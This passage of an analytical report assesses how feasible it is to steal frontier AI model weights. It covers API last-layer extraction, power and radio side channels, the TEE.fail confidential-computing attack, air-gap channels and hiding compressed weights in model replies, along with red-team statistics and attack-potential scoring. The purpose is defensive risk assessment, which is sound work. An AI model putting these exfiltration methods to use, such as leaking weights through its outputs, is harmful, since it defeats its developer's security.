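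The last layer is a small part of the model. In a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,000, it would have 800 million weights, or about 1 percent of the total. An amateur could afford the $20 attack, but RAND's score of 1 for OC1 can still be right, because the last layer hardly helps a thief get the other 99 percent. The RAND experts' opinions of extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Some of them may have been thinking of one layer and others of the whole model.

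Carlini's team reported that OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs in response. Later, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposed altering the scores slightly so that an attacker can't determine h, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* examined the layer beneath the last one. Other query attacks recover whole networks, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they work only on fairly small, simple networks and rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit. Large language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer.

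Qaiss and colleagues studied a different approach, inferring the weights from a chip's power use. Other researchers had already done this for a few weights at a time. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who receives a noise-free signal, and counted how many recordings of the chip at work, called traces, the attacker would need to make a working copy of an image-recognition model.

| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
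|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher, for comparison | 1, as modelled | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image model | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

A small amount of noise could multiply these numbers by a hundred. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. One reason is that neural networks discard information at each stage of processing, so the data in deep layers vary less and give the attacker less to compare. Another is that computers round the results of their arithmetic, so many different guesses for a weight produce the same number.

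All of these models are tiny compared with a frontier language model, and the work assumes the attacker can hold and measure the device, such as a smart camera. Access may become less of a barrier, since *Kraken* (2026) reports the first proof of concept for picking up radio leakage from a language model at a distance, with the model running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It also notes that companies that adapt a public model often change only a small subset of its weights, so a thief would need to extract only those. This makes such companies easier targets than a developer that has never published its base model.

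The AES result supports RAND's view that a key is a more realistic target for side channels than the weights. RAND also cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to recover decryption keys from outside the room. An analyst should therefore leave the side-channel scores low for stealing the weights directly, and check separately whether any key protecting the weights is exposed.

### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

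Confidential computing is a set of chip features that encrypt a program's memory while it runs, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, to prove to a distant user that the protection is on. A developer could use this to run its model in somebody else's data centre. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should work on, with help from more than 20 experts. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other components came fourth in importance.

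In October 2025 researchers disclosed an attack on this protection, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed a device between a server's memory and its processor and watched the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, and this revealed enough to recover secret keys. The attack worked on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With the keys from an Intel machine, the researchers could forge attestations, and they passed NVIDIA's check for protected graphics chips while running the work without protection.

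Chuang and colleagues built such equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. But they assumed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which they modified.

Both vendors replied that physical attacks were outside what their products promised to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that two earlier attacks of this kind, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked on an older generation of memory. The vendors' replies don't indicate how difficult the attack is, so they are not a reason for a low feasibility score. If anything, they mean that the weakness will last. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current processors with an update, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE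 Anchor*, judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. RAND gives a 1 to OC1, OC2 and OC3 for penetrating physical hardware security, and says that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill. Chuang and colleagues' result contradicts that explanation, at least for server memory. (RAND's own examples for the row are smartcards and specialised security chips, which may be harder to break.)

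The fall in price affects the scores less than it might seem. A criminal gang with a $1 million budget could already afford the earlier price of $170,000. Amateurs can now afford the equipment, but they still can't get into a data centre. Insiders gain the most because they have access but not a gang's budget. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that the attack takes $1,000 and 15 minutes, and concludes that data-centre security is the only barrier to it. A score of 1 is hard to defend for a technician who can open the server and has administrator rights on it.

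The attacker may not need access to the developer's machine. Sakurai describes an attacker who owns a genuine server, breaks its protection at leisure, and then passes it off as a machine in a trusted data centre. Guards at the data centre do not help if the developer's system would send weights to any machine with a valid attestation. Sakurai proposes that each organisation issue certificates for its own processors, and Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started checking where a machine is. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation keys.

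### Crossing an air gap

Academic researchers have found inventive ways to get data out of air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. RAND lists malware that makes a computer's internal speaker transmit data by ultrasound, a data cable that acts as a 6 GHz radio antenna, and a memory bus that emits a Wi-Fi signal. Mordechai Guri, an Israeli researcher, has published many of these methods.

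The tools investigators have caught are much simpler. All 17 malware families in ESET's survey used USB drives. According to RAND, almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when somebody plugged in the drive, and almost half let the operators send commands in as well as take data out. Many went unnoticed for years.

If a fifth of all such tools used exotic channels, and investigators were as likely to catch those tools as the others, the chance of finding none among 17 would be 0.8¹⁷, or about 2 percent. Exotic channels are therefore probably rare, unless they are much harder to detect. That is possible, because searching USB drives would not reveal data sent by ultrasound.

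File size also explains why attackers prefer USB drives. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, which a covert channel running at an assumed 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to send. The same channel could send a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second. Covert channels are therefore a reason to worry about keys and passwords on an isolated network, but they give little reason to raise RAND's score of 4 for OC5, since known USB tools already support that score.

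RAND also cites badBIOS as malware that communicated across an air gap. A security researcher described it in 2013, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it existed. The row would be the same without it, but an analyst who counts reported cases as evidence of use should check whether anyone besides the original source has seen them.

### Moving the weights out

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy several terabytes without setting off an alarm. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much compression would help. They assume that the attacker already controls the server and can read the weights unencrypted, which skips most of what RAND's grid is about. The attacker then hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies to accounts that the attacker controls. Brown and colleagues give the time this takes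 as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker uses, and s the share of that data that can carry hidden information. If the defender has a chance p of noticing on any given day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

For a model the size of GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of 10 percent, and p = 0.1 percent. The table applies their formula to those values and includes a column for a defender ten times as likely to notice.

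| What users receive | Compression | Days needed | Success if p = 0.1 percent | Success if p = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | 6,000 | 0.2 percent | Almost 0 |
| Text only | 16 times | 375 | 69 percent | 2 percent |
| Text and images | None | 118 | 89 percent | 31 percent |
| Text and images | 16 times | 7 | 99 percent | 93 percent |

Compression and p both matter a great deal in the text-only case, but p is a guess. The table uses the highest figures for accounts and hidden share that Brown and colleagues consider plausible, so its results favour the attacker. The formula also leaves out the chance that a busier attacker is easier to notice.

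The evidence for compression is mixed. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Brown and colleagues cut storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, with accuracy falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits per weight. They had repaired the larger model with a twentieth as much extra training, which may explain the difference. Their most striking figure, 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-weight model, is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and they did not run full tests of whether that model still worked.

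Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a defense against the same leak in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model picks its words partly at random, but given the same prompt and random seed, it should produce almost the same reply. A separate trusted server can therefore rerun replies and flag words the model would have been unlikely to choose. The researchers tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On a 30-billion-weight model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take about one day would take more than 200 days.

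The paper's false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the body gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. For every million honest items checked, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100.

If the hidden share in Brown and colleagues' formula is 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent, the compressed text-only theft takes 7,500 days, or about 20 years, instead of 375 days. This estimate roughly combines two studies with different set-ups, and it covers only text sent through the checked replies. An intruder with another way to get the data out would not be affected. RAND's grid has no separate row for copying the weights out, so neither study directly changes a published score, but both matter to an analyst estimating the chance of a complete theft.

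### How often attackers use a published flaw

Nobody has publicly reported a theft that used any of the techniques above to get a frontier model. Sceptics say this is normal and that most demonstrated attacks are never used outside the laboratory. Data on ordinary software flaws give them some support. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. At the end of 2025 it listed roughly 1,500 of the more than 300,000 flaws with public identifiers, or about half a percent. Studies that count signs of exploitation more broadly have put the share nearer 5 percent. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, gives most flaws a very low probability.

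Spectre is the best example for sceptics who doubt that laboratory attacks are used in practice. In January 2018 researchers showed that a program could read other programs' data by exploiting the way modern processors run some instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The flaw affected most computers then in use, and researchers have since published many variants. Yet there is no well-known, publicly confirmed case of criminals or spies using Spectre or a variant against a real victim.

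Some attacks may have been used without being publicly reported, because covert attacks are designed to avoid detection. A Spectre-type attack, for example, reads memory by measuring timing differences and leaves little for an investigator to find. States have also used techniques years before the public learned of them, as with the forged certificate in Flame. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities also leaves out flaws for which defenders have no clear action to take. An attack like TEE.fail, which the vendors do not plan to fix, might therefore not appear there even if somebody had used it.

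A lack of reports is better evidence that attackers aren't using a method if the method would leave traces. Malware on a USB drive leaves files, and investigators have found plenty of it but no ultrasound tools, which is some evidence that attackers aren't using such tools. A device that passively listens to a chip leaves nothing on the chip, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence.

The base rates also reflect what attackers chose to do when they had thousands of flaws to pick from, while RAND's scores apply when a particular method is necessary. The base rates are a reasonable guide for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who mostly use whatever is cheap and available. A 5 percent share of all published flaws is of little use in judging an OC5 operation against a single well-defended target.

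### Grading a demonstration

An analyst using laboratory results should ask the same five questions about each one and write the answers next to the score.

| Question | Reason to move the score more | Reason to move it less |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the researchers assume? | The access that an outsider or ordinary customer has | Control of the server, or a device in the researchers' hands |
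| What did the equipment cost? | Less than the budget of the class being scored, where cost was the obstacle | More than that budget, or cost was never the obstacle |
| Can others repeat it? | Independent teams got it to work on several products | One team, one product, or a simulation |
| What defences did the target have? | Current products with normal protections on | Old hardware, small models or protections switched off |
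| Is there any sign of use? | Confirmed cases, or related tools found in real attacks | None, for an attack that would leave traces |

The next table applies the questions to five of the demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Access assumed | Cost | Repeatability | Target's defences | Sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer through the API | Ordinary customer | Under $20 | Several production models | Live commercial services in 2024 | None reported |
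| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with similar attacks on older memory | Current processors, updated | None reported |
| Power analysis of whole models | Device in hand | Not the limiting factor | Simulated | None, and no noise | None reported |
| Exotic air-gap channels | Malware already on the isolated computer | Varies | Many published variants | Varies | Known tools use USB drives |
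| Compressed weights hidden in replies | Server already compromised | 200,000 accounts | One team, small models | Traffic checks assumed, not tested | None reported |

Adding these answers into a total isn't useful, because one bad answer can outweigh four good ones. The last-layer attack does well on access, cost and defences, but it recovers too little of the model to raise any score in RAND's extraction row. TEE.fail does well on cost, repeatability and defences, and some insiders have the access it needs. For a developer whose weights depend on the hardware it attacks, TEE.fail justifies raising the OC3 score from 1 to at least 2. It doesn't justify raising the OC1 or OC2 scores unless the developer's systems would accept a stranger's machine.

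## Red teams and penetration tests as a check on the scores

A laboratory demonstration can show that a technique works, but not that an attacker could use it to get past a particular company's defences. A company can test that more directly by hiring people to attack it. To check one cell of a feasibility table, it gives a team the people, time, money and starting access of one attacker class, names a target, and sees whether the team reaches it. An OC2 test would use one person with broad security skills, a few weeks, $10,000 and no starting access. The target should be a dummy file as large as the real weights, on an equally well-guarded server, because a successful test on the real weights would create another copy to protect.

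A team that may use any method will choose the easiest one. Its result is evidence about whether the class of attacker it imitates can get in at all, but only weak evidence about any single method. To check the score for one method, the company has to restrict the team to that method or ask it to log every method it tries, including the ones that fail. A developer that tests itself is also checking its own version of the table, not RAND's scores for an average company.

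### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

A penetration test looks for flaws in a defined scope, such as one application or one part of a network. In a red-team exercise, testers pursue a goal and try to stay unnoticed. According to IBM's *Red teaming redefined*, only the red-team exercise checks whether staff and their tools would detect and respond to a realistic attack.

A penetration test is good evidence about one of the three conditions behind a RAND score, whether the weakness exists. A red-team exercise also shows whether somebody can exploit it while defenders are on watch. Neither measures whether an attacker would be willing to try, because testers work under contract and don't risk prison or retaliation.

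An organisation can also run an "assumed breach" exercise, in which it gives testers the access an intruder would have after an initial success. This measures the chance that the later steps of a theft succeed if the earlier ones have, which an analyst needs to multiply the probabilities of the steps correctly.

The Bank of England launched CBEST, its scheme for red-team exercises, in 2014 for firms at the core of the British financial system. Testers base each exercise on intelligence about real attackers, and leading one requires special qualifications and many hours of work in financial services. CBEST helped to inspire TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework, which national regulators across the EU can adopt. FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, now calls for red-team exercises too, but leaves their design mostly open. IBM points out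 that a provider could claim compliance after either a superficial phishing campaign or a simulation of a complete data theft. A company's statement that it has passed a red-team exercise therefore means little without a description of the exercise.

### What CISA's red teams achieved

CISA runs red-team assessments of government bodies and infrastructure operators and occasionally publishes the results without naming the organisation. The table covers five of these assessments. The "domain" is the system that manages accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows computers, so an intruder who controls it can log in as almost anyone.

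| Organisation | How the team got in | Timing | How far it got | Did defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Fraudulent emails | Three months in total | Control of the domain, but neither of two target servers | No |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Web server without a patch, and a fraudulent email | Five months before the team told the defenders | Control of the domain, then into partner organisations | Not as an intrusion by the team |
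| Infrastructure operator, reported in 2024 | Back door left over from earlier security testing | Domain about two weeks after entry | Several sensitive systems, but not the industrial control network | Mostly after CISA reported the flaw |
| Government body, reported in 2026 | Default password, then fraudulent emails from an internal address | Ran alongside the water utility's test | All the sensitive systems it targeted | No |
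| Water utility, reported in 2026 | Fraudulent emails | Defenders isolated three computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes | Control of the domain, after a fresh start from inside | Yes |

Most of these routes match rows in RAND's grid that score high for OC3: social engineering (5), flaws that already have a patch (4) and, in the 2026 government test, exposed credentials. RAND has no row for access that earlier testers left open. The closest is incorrect configuration, which scores 3.

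Whether the 2022 test succeeded depends on the definition of success. The organisation asked the team to reach two particular servers. A login prompt that required a second proof of identity stopped the team at one, and it ran out of time to carry out its plan for reaching the other. The team met neither of the organisation's goals, but it succeeded by RAND's definition because it controlled three workstations next to the target systems and had moved much closer to them. CISA (2023) described the organisation's security as mature, yet the organisation's defenders did not detect the team even when it tried to provoke a response.

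The federal agency's test was the longest, and most of the staff had no notice of it. CISA calls this type of assessment SILENTSHIELD and designs it to imitate a state attacker. The agency had left a known flaw in a web server open for three months, and took more than two weeks to install the patch after the testers reported it. On the Windows network, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the exposed accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The team needed no secret tools for any of this, and CISA noted that the first phase succeeded with publicly known techniques, so the test is better evidence about OC3 than about a state operation at full strength.

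An intrusion described as "undetected" may still have been partly detected. Security software at the agency quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators investigated odd network activity for weeks without telling the security team. In one afternoon, a bug in one of the testers' programs generated 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 125 afternoons to copy. The incident suggests that some large organisations would miss the start of such a transfer, but it doesn't show that a thief could take the weights from a developer that limits outgoing traffic.

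The infrastructure operator in the 2024 report did better against email attacks. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the red team emailed 13 employees and one ran two malicious files, but a technical control the team hadn't known about blocked both. According to the same report, which gives a rare hint about unpublished tests, CISA's teams often gain access to the domain and seldom meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly.

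News reports on the two 2026 tests focused on different results. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, emphasised how fast the water utility's defenders reacted, while Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, stressed that CISA's team took control of both organisations' domains. Both accounts are accurate. The utility blocked the attack from outside, so the team asked for a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the attack, and took over the domain from there. The defenders later stopped the team again at the edge of the industrial control network. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting staff act quickly, rather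 than to a bigger budget.

Judging by the utility's test, an attacker's chance of getting established from outside looks low, but the chance of going further from a machine inside looks high. A single verdict of "passed" or "compromised" would leave out one of these results.

### How many tests a score needs

If each test has the same chance p of success and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

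p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound is 45 percent after five failures (1 − 0.549), 20.6 percent after 13, and 19.3 percent after 14. A company therefore needs 14 failed attacks in a row before the tests alone support a score of 1 (up to 20 percent). The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every test succeeds.

| Result | 95 percent bound on the chance of success | Scores that remain possible |
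|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 test | At least 5 percent | 1 to 5 |
| 2 successes in 2 | At least 22 percent | 2 to 5 |
| 5 successes in 5 | At least 55 percent | 3 to 5 |
| 5 failures in 5 | At most 45 percent | 1 to 3 |
| 14 failures in 14 | At most 19 percent | 1 |

Tests are much better at showing that a company is vulnerable than at showing that it is safe. Two successful attacks in two tests rule out a score of 1, but establishing a 1 takes 14 failed attacks in a row. Even a company that deserves its 1 will usually fall short of that. If the true chance of success is 10 percent, the probability that all 14 attacks fail is 0.9¹⁴, or 23 percent. After a single success, the company would need 22 tests in total, with no further successes, to get the upper bound on the chance of success back under 20 percent.

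CISA's results show how little five tests can establish. Fraudulent emails gave the team a working foothold at four of the five organisations, or at three if the utility's quick isolation counts as a failure. The lower bound on the success rate is 34 percent for four successes and 19 percent for three. Either count is consistent with RAND's score of 5 for social engineering by OC3, but also with a score of 2, and three successes are barely consistent with a 1. The calculation also assumes that the five organisations were a random sample, which they were not.

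The bound is a strict standard because it leaves out everything the analyst knew beforehand. If the analyst instead started by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, five failures would leave a 74 percent chance that p is below 20 percent (1 − 0.8⁶). That is a reasonable basis for a provisional score of 1, but not for a promise to the public.

A few tests can also settle a large disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert puts an attack's chance of success at 30 percent, another puts it at 70 percent, and the analyst finds them equally credible. Three failed attempts have a probability of 0.7³, or 34 percent, if the first expert is right, and 0.3³, or 3 percent, if the second is right. After three failures, the analyst should be about 93 percent confident in the lower figure. If the experts had said 10 and 30 percent, the same three failures would raise confidence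 in the lower figure only to 68 percent.

All these calculations are valid only if the tests are independent. Fourteen attempts by the same team against the same network may all fail because of a single blind spot. If the company fixes what each test finds, its security improves, but the early results no longer describe its current defences. Testing fourteen different companies would be a better check on a general table like RAND's, and having fourteen different teams test one developer would be a better check on that developer's scores.

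### How tests differ from real attacks

Some rules, most clearly time limits, make testers weaker than the attackers they imitate. The 2022 team had a workable plan for one of its two servers when the test ended. An OC4 operation with a year to work could have continued. Testers also have a duty to their client. At the infrastructure operator in the 2024 report, CISA immediately disclosed the flaw it had used to get in, and the defenders then found much of the team's activity and cut the team back to four machines.

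Later in the same test, the organisation's contacts and the red team agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw. From then on, the team had an easier task than a real attacker would. Someone who saw only the final list of compromised systems would not know that the rules had changed partway through, in ways that both helped and hindered the team.

The scale of an attack also affects its chance of success. The 2022 team began with emails to seven people, two of whom let it in, while the later team wrote to 13 people. If each recipient has an independent 1-in-13 chance of running a malicious file, 13 emails produce at least one victim 65 percent of the time, and 100 emails almost always do. A real gang might send hundreds. But more victims would not have helped if the operator's technical control had blocked every file in the same way. An analyst therefore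 needs to know what stopped the attack before scaling up a test result.

Several of RAND's rows are nearly impossible to test. A red team can't threaten an employee's family, seize a building by force, or spend years training an agent to apply for a job. A tester can pose as a recruiter and offer money, but employees who refuse a stranger's offer may accept one when they are in debt or angry with their manager. Court cases and expert judgement are weak evidence about bribery and extortion, but they will remain better than tests.

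A red team could buy a zero-day, but using it in a test risks exposing a flaw that may have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few clients would pay for that. The client can instead assume that the flaw worked and give the team the access it would have provided. This tests every later barrier, but the chance of finding the flaw has to be estimated from other evidence, such as market prices and leaked tools.

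What the testers and defenders know can bias a result either way. Testers who know nothing about a company spend part of a short test learning what a patient spy would already have discovered. Testers with full network diagrams may succeed where an outsider would not, although some of that knowledge is realistic when the test simulates an insider. Defenders can also seem better than they are if they know the testers' methods. Staff at the federal agency were used to catching their own internal red teams, and CISA found that a new team with different methods got around nearly all of the agency's detection. A developer that uses the same testing firm every year could overrate its detection in the same way.

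Tests can create risks. A participant in an official programme for finding flaws probably left the back door described in the 2024 report, and the organisation's defenders didn't know it was there.

### Tests of AI developers

All five of CISA's published tests targeted government bodies or infrastructure operators. Their results carry over fairly well to the early steps of a weight theft, because AI companies also rely on email, passwords and office networks. They are much weaker evidence about the last steps, such as getting a file of several terabytes off specialised servers.

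Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, considered how governments or industry could check developers' security. They studied seven American compliance regimes, from sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched three for AI. Only the strictest, which Congress would have to establish by law, includes independent penetration tests by the government. The other two rely on regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. The researchers also suggest giving developers more access to voluntary government penetration testing.

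A vulnerability scan mostly checks for known flaws and bad settings, which cover a few of the grid's 38 rows, and it can't show whether anybody would notice an intruder. Government testers could presumably draw on secret knowledge of how states attack, which would make their results more useful for OC4 than a commercial firm's. Even so, a narrowly scoped penetration test could miss a route through a supplier or an employee's laptop at home.

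Developers have good reason not to publish full test reports, since a list of unfixed flaws would help a thief. RAND accepts that developers hold security information they can't responsibly share, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. A developer could still publish the design and outcome of a test at little risk: the number of testers, their time and budget, the access they started with, the target, the forbidden methods, how far they got and when the defenders noticed. Without these details, nobody could use a statement that outside testers did not reach the weights to check a score.

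The most important figure to publish is the total number of tests, because a company that commissions several can publish only the most favourable. If testers succeed against a company 60 percent of the time, the chance that they will fail in at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. CISA's published results may instead be worse than the average of all its assessments, because it publishes few of them, mostly tests organisations that ask, and chooses cases with lessons for other defenders.

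### Which classes a test can represent

A faithful test costs more when the attacker has a larger budget. The table multiplies each class's top budget by 14, the number of consecutive failures needed to support a score of 1.

| Class | Time per test | Cost of 14 tests at the top budget | What a test can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Days | $14,000 | The number of amateurs who might try |
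| OC2 | Weeks | $140,000 | An attacker's freedom to move on to an easier company |
| OC3 | Months | $14 million | Threats, real bribes and a criminal's attitude to risk |
| OC4 | A year | $140 million | Secret tools and agents who already have jobs |
| OC5 | Years | $14 billion | Most of what sets the class apart |

A developer can easily afford enough tests to support a score for OC1 and OC2. For OC3, 14 full-scale tests would be expensive, but a few would still rule out some scores. The insider half of the class is cheap to imitate, because the developer only has to give a tester an ordinary employee's account and badge and see what they can reach. Running that test separately from the outside attack would also show how much of an OC3 score comes from the insider.

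A failed test provides very little evidence about OC4 and OC5, because the team will have lacked most of what a state could bring. A successful one is still useful, because a state can do anything that a small team with public tools can do. The federal agency's defeat by publicly known techniques is therefore evidence against low OC4 and OC5 scores for organisations like it. The water utility's quick reaction to three fraudulent emails is no evidence that it would notice a state with a stock of zero-days.

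## Scoring by attack potential: the product-certification and automotive methods

Red-team tests reveal little about the strongest attackers, and an expert who gives only a probability doesn't show how they reached it. Laboratories that certify security products instead list what an attack requires, such as a month of an expert's time and a specialised instrument, assign points to each requirement, and add them up. They call the total the attack potential. A higher total means a more difficult attack, the reverse of RAND's scale.

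### Common Criteria's five factors

The best-known version belongs to Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards. An annex to its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) lists the points. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide from the evaluation company atsec, the methodology has the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022, and certifiers stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous edition after June 2024.

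| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from looking for the weakness to finishing the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month. Two to six months score 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 in turn, and anything longer 19 |
| Expertise in this type of product | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of this particular target | Public 0, restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3, sensitive (known to certain teams) 7, critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
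| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy (less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product) 1, moderate (less than a month and fewer than 100 copies) 4, difficult (a month or more, or at least 100 copies) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

If the window of opportunity is too short for the attack, the attack is impossible and gets no total. Otherwise the total falls into one of five bands.

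| Total | Attack potential required |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

The easiest successful attack determines the result. A product evaluated for the highest level of resistance fails if an attack with a total of 21 breaks it, however many harder attacks it withstands. Common Criteria acknowledges that nobody has proven the values mathematically, and lets evaluators choose a value between two levels. The factors also overlap, since an expert with good equipment may need less time, so evaluators use the working combination with the lowest total.

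The methodology's worked example shows how much a score depends on reading the definitions. Users log in to a computer terminal with a code of at least four digits. An attacker can try about one code a minute, and there are 5,026 possible four-digit codes, so guessing the code takes 2,513 minutes on average, about 42 hours. The attack's total score under Common Criteria is 1, because a layman with standard equipment and "easy" access could carry it out in days.

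In the points table, an attack taking days scores 1 and easy access scores 1, for a total of 2. But easy access means less than a day, and 42 hours is longer, so the access might be moderate, which would raise the total to 5. A total of 1 is correct only if the access counts as unlimited, because nobody guards the terminals. The example also puts the result below Basic, although Basic now starts at 0. All three totals are far below 10, so the band is the same here, but a four-point difference could move a harder attack into another band.

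### Finding an attack and repeating it

Common Criteria's general method gives a single total for finding an attack and carrying it out, while the smart-card rules score the two separately and add the results. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls them identification and exploitation. Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation is the effort a different attacker needs to repeat it on another card, given step-by-step instructions.

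In slides on smart-card security, Thiebeauld (2015) assigned these points to an attack that extracts a secret key from a chip by statistical analysis.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month, 3 | Under a day, 3 |
| Expertise | Expert, 5 | Proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical, 6 | Public, 0 |
| Copies needed | Fewer than ten, 0 | Fewer than ten, 0 |
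| Equipment | Specialised, 3 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26. The smart-card bands start at 16 for Basic, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High, so this attack is Moderate. Six of the 26 points come from the secrecy of the chip's design, so if the design leaked, the total would fall to 20, which is Basic.

If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, ENISA gives no points for exploitation (repeating the attack), because the instructions for later attackers would already contain the key. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything with later ones. It calls this a worst case, since rival criminals may keep their methods to themselves.

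CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, gives two reasons for a separate smart-card table: attacks develop extremely quickly, and powerful ones are not necessarily costly. Rating the development of an attack separately from its execution would also help with model weights. A thief could buy the same model of security chip that a developer uses, spend months learning to break it at home, and then need only a short time with the developer's own machine. Guards and cameras make only the second phase harder. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) applies the two-phase method to larger protected hardware, which is closer to what a data centre contains.

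### The rules for cars

The car industry turned attack potential into a feasibility rating much like the one in RAND's grid. Under ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021), the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts identify what an attacker could damage and by what path, then rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low.

They can reach the rating in three ways. One is attack potential. Another is the exploitability part of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws. In version 3 of CVSS, the usual formula is

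exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four letters stand for the attack vector (how close the attacker has to get), the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Each has a fixed value below 1. The last way uses the attack vector alone, which suits an early design with few details. The table shows the standard's suggested conversions, with the CVSS bands as TH Nürnberg, a German technical university, reproduces them in software documentation.

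| Feasibility | Attack potential | CVSS exploitability | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0–13 | 2.96–3.89 | Network |
| Medium | 14–19 | 2.00–2.95 | Adjacent network |
| Low | 20–24 | 1.06–1.99 | Local |
| Very low | 25 or more | 0.12–1.05 | Physical |

Analysts then combine feasibility with the impact of a successful attack to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix is below.

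| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

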